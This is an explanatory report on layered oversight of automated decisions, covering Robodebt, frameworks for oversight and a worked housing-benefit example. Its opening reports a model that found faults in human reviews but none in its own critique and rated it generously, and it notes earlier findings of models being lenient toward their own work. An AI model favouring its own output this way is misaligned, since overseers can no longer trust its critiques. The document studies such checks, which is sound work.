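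The model found faults in all four human reviews but none in its own critique. It inferred a rating of 8 from that critique, while people who read the same critique gave the paper 5 or 6. The rating alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because the model also inferred an 8 from two of the human reviews. Finding no faults in its own critique is more suspicious, and it fits earlier experiments in which models were lenient towards their own work.

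### Robodebt: findings that went nowhere

The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by income averaging. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no income and were entitled to benefits. If the person couldn't produce old payslips to disprove the figure, the government demanded money back. The scheme, which used a simple rule and no language model, unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

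The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, traced what became of the warnings.

| Check | What it established | Where the finding stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers, 2014 | Averaging would need a change in the law | The scheme began without one |
| Individual reviews and appeals | Particular debts were wrong | Officials corrected or cancelled those debts |
| Tribunal members, from 2017 | Averaging alone could not prove a debt | The rulings were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases |
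| The Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017 | The system was hard to use and poorly explained | The report did not settle whether averaging was lawful, and ministers cited it in the scheme's defence |
| A Federal Court case, 2019 | The government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful | The government stopped relying on averaging alone |

The department could have appealed the tribunal's rulings to its higher level, which published its decisions, but it let the rulings stand and kept using the same method on other people. The losing side therefore controlled whether a damaging ruling became widely known. An earlier court case had ended without a judgment after the government reduced the claimant's debt to zero.

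The Ombudsman's inquiry examined the scheme as a whole, so it could have connected the individual cases. But the Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position. The Ombudsman depended on the department under review for information, much as evaluators depend on AI companies for records.

In terms of the earlier formula, detection worked but correction failed. Another tribunal with the same powers would have cancelled more debts without changing the method that produced them. The Commission recommended publishing tribunal decisions of wider legal importance and setting up a system to bring them to the attention of the department's head.

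### Frameworks for connecting layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes linked layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist overrides an AI reading of a brain scan. In systemic oversight, developers study many outputs over days or weeks and change the system, for instance by retraining it. In compliance oversight, officers enforce laws and contracts. Anyone who notices a risk they cannot fix alerts another layer, which is the kind of link that Robodebt lacked. For example, a radiologist who keeps seeing the same false alarm would correct each report and also tell the developers.

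The framework gives these roles to people with assigned duties, so a patient's complaint has an effect only if one of them receives it and passes it on. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

Researchers turned an oversight framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example showed that two people shared the oversight role and that each might leave a problem to the other. The exercise shows that the template can expose gaps on paper, but it did not test whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

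A flag achieves little if the person who receives it approves everything. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) distinguish substantive oversight, in which people meaningfully review, challenge, override and escalate, from ceremonial oversight, which produces only a signature. They examined 122 studies and found frequent calls for human oversight that did not specify who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule the system. They rated only 23% of the studies as high quality. None of the eight public test collections they list measures whether oversight is substantive.

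An operator could roughly measure how well a reviewer catches errors by slipping known errors into the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. Approval rates are less useful, because a reviewer who approves 99% of cases may be careless or checking a very good system.

Companies have a much older scheme called the three lines of defence. The managers who run an activity control its risks, specialists in risk and compliance check the managers, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed that AI companies use the scheme. It clarifies who should handle each risk, but there is little evidence that it reduces harm. Many banks had adopted it before the financial crisis of 2008, and in 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that it had given them a misplaced sense of security. All three lines are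 also inside the company, so they offer little protection when the board wants to release a risky product.

### Choices for a designer

The order of the checks matters because each one changes what the next receives. Fixed code and self-critique can come first because they use few enough resources to check every output. Later critics will then see mostly sound work, so the earlier calculation of false alarms applies to them. People are most useful while a decision is still open. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the lead researcher approved each design before seeing the results, so a striking result could not make a weak design more tempting to approve. No group in the experiment had a person approve only at the end, so the benefit of this order is unmeasured.

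Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for dividing a person's attention between an approval point and general supervision. The share to spend at the approval point is

λ* = (1/ψ_A) · ln(χ · n · ψ_A / ψ_Z)

where n is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates at that stage, ψ_A and ψ_Z are the productivity of attention at the approval point and in general supervision, and χ is higher when the candidates are closer in quality. If χ is 2, ψ_A is 4 and ψ_Z is 2, the share is 35% for one candidate and 62% for three. If χ · n · ψ_A is no greater than ψ_Z, the approval point is not worth having. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system. The formula also assumes that extra candidates create a burden that only an approval point can relieve, which largely guarantees that more candidates will call for more approval.

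*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* recommends that whoever writes a critique should not also decide what follows from it, and that someone else should check the evidence, the interpretation and whether the fault is serious enough to justify the decision. A model's critique should at least be checked in a fresh conversation, and preferably by a critic with different evidence, such as program code or the original documents. If checking a critique is quicker than writing one, this takes less time than a second full review. In the paper's example, two full reviews and two checks replace four full reviews, so if a check takes half as long as a review, the total time falls by a quarter.

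A designer must also decide whether a later critic sees the earlier verdict. Seeing it saves time and directs attention to a possible fault, but it may anchor the critic's judgement. One compromise is for a human critic to record a provisional judgement from the original material, then read the AI's critique and explain any change. This keeps the first judgement independent but gives up much of the saved time, so an operator might reserve it for serious decisions. The studies in this section did not compare these arrangements.

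Complaints should be pooled because the people who handle them rarely see enough individually to notice a pattern. If 40 people complain about the same fault and 20 staff share the work evenly, each sees about two cases. Staff should record the suspected cause of each complaint as well as its outcome, and a set number of similar complaints should trigger a search for other people affected. With a lower threshold, investigators find faults sooner but also investigate more coincidences.

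Finally, someone must be required to respond to criticism. Robodebt suggests that this duty should not depend on the losing side choosing to appeal. A named official could have a fixed time to correct the cause of the problem or publish reasons for refusing, and an outside body could have the power to suspend the practice if the official does neither. That body would need the internal legal advice as well as the complaints.

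### One complaint through the system

In an invented example, a city uses an AI assistant to decide claims for housing benefit. The assistant refuses Amira's claim because it treats a one-off payment of £1,200 in back pay as her monthly income. The table shows how a system built on the choices above handles the case.

| Step | What happens | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code repeats the calculation | The sum is correct, so the refusal passes | Experiments support such checks, but only for faults that code can test |
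| A fresh copy of the model compares the refusal with the rules | It misreads the payment in the same way | Experiments find less leniency in a fresh context, but many shared errors |
| Amira appeals, and a caseworker judges her payslips before seeing the AI's reasoning | The caseworker grants the claim | Records show that many appeals succeed; hiding the AI's reasoning is untested here |
| Staff record the cause, and the fifth similar complaint in a month triggers a search | The search finds 300 wrong refusals from the past year | No trial; Robodebt shows what can happen without this step |
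| A named official has 30 days to fix the cause or publish reasons for refusing | The official corrects the rule and reopens all 300 cases | No trial of the deadline or the duty to reply |
| An ombudsman with full access checks the repair and can suspend further refusals | The ombudsman confirms that the 300 people have received their money | Case reports only; no measured effect on later errors |

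Amira's appeal corrects one refusal, while the search and the official's response correct 300. Nobody has tested these last two steps, even though they have the largest effect.

They also depend on enough people complaining. The 300 wrong refusals in a year average 25 a month, so five complaints a month would require one in five people to appeal. At Medicare Advantage's 11.5% appeal rate, the city would receive about three a month and would usually miss the fault. At the insurance marketplace plans' 0.3% rate, it would receive about one a year. The ombudsman would then have to examine a random sample of refusals that nobody had appealed.
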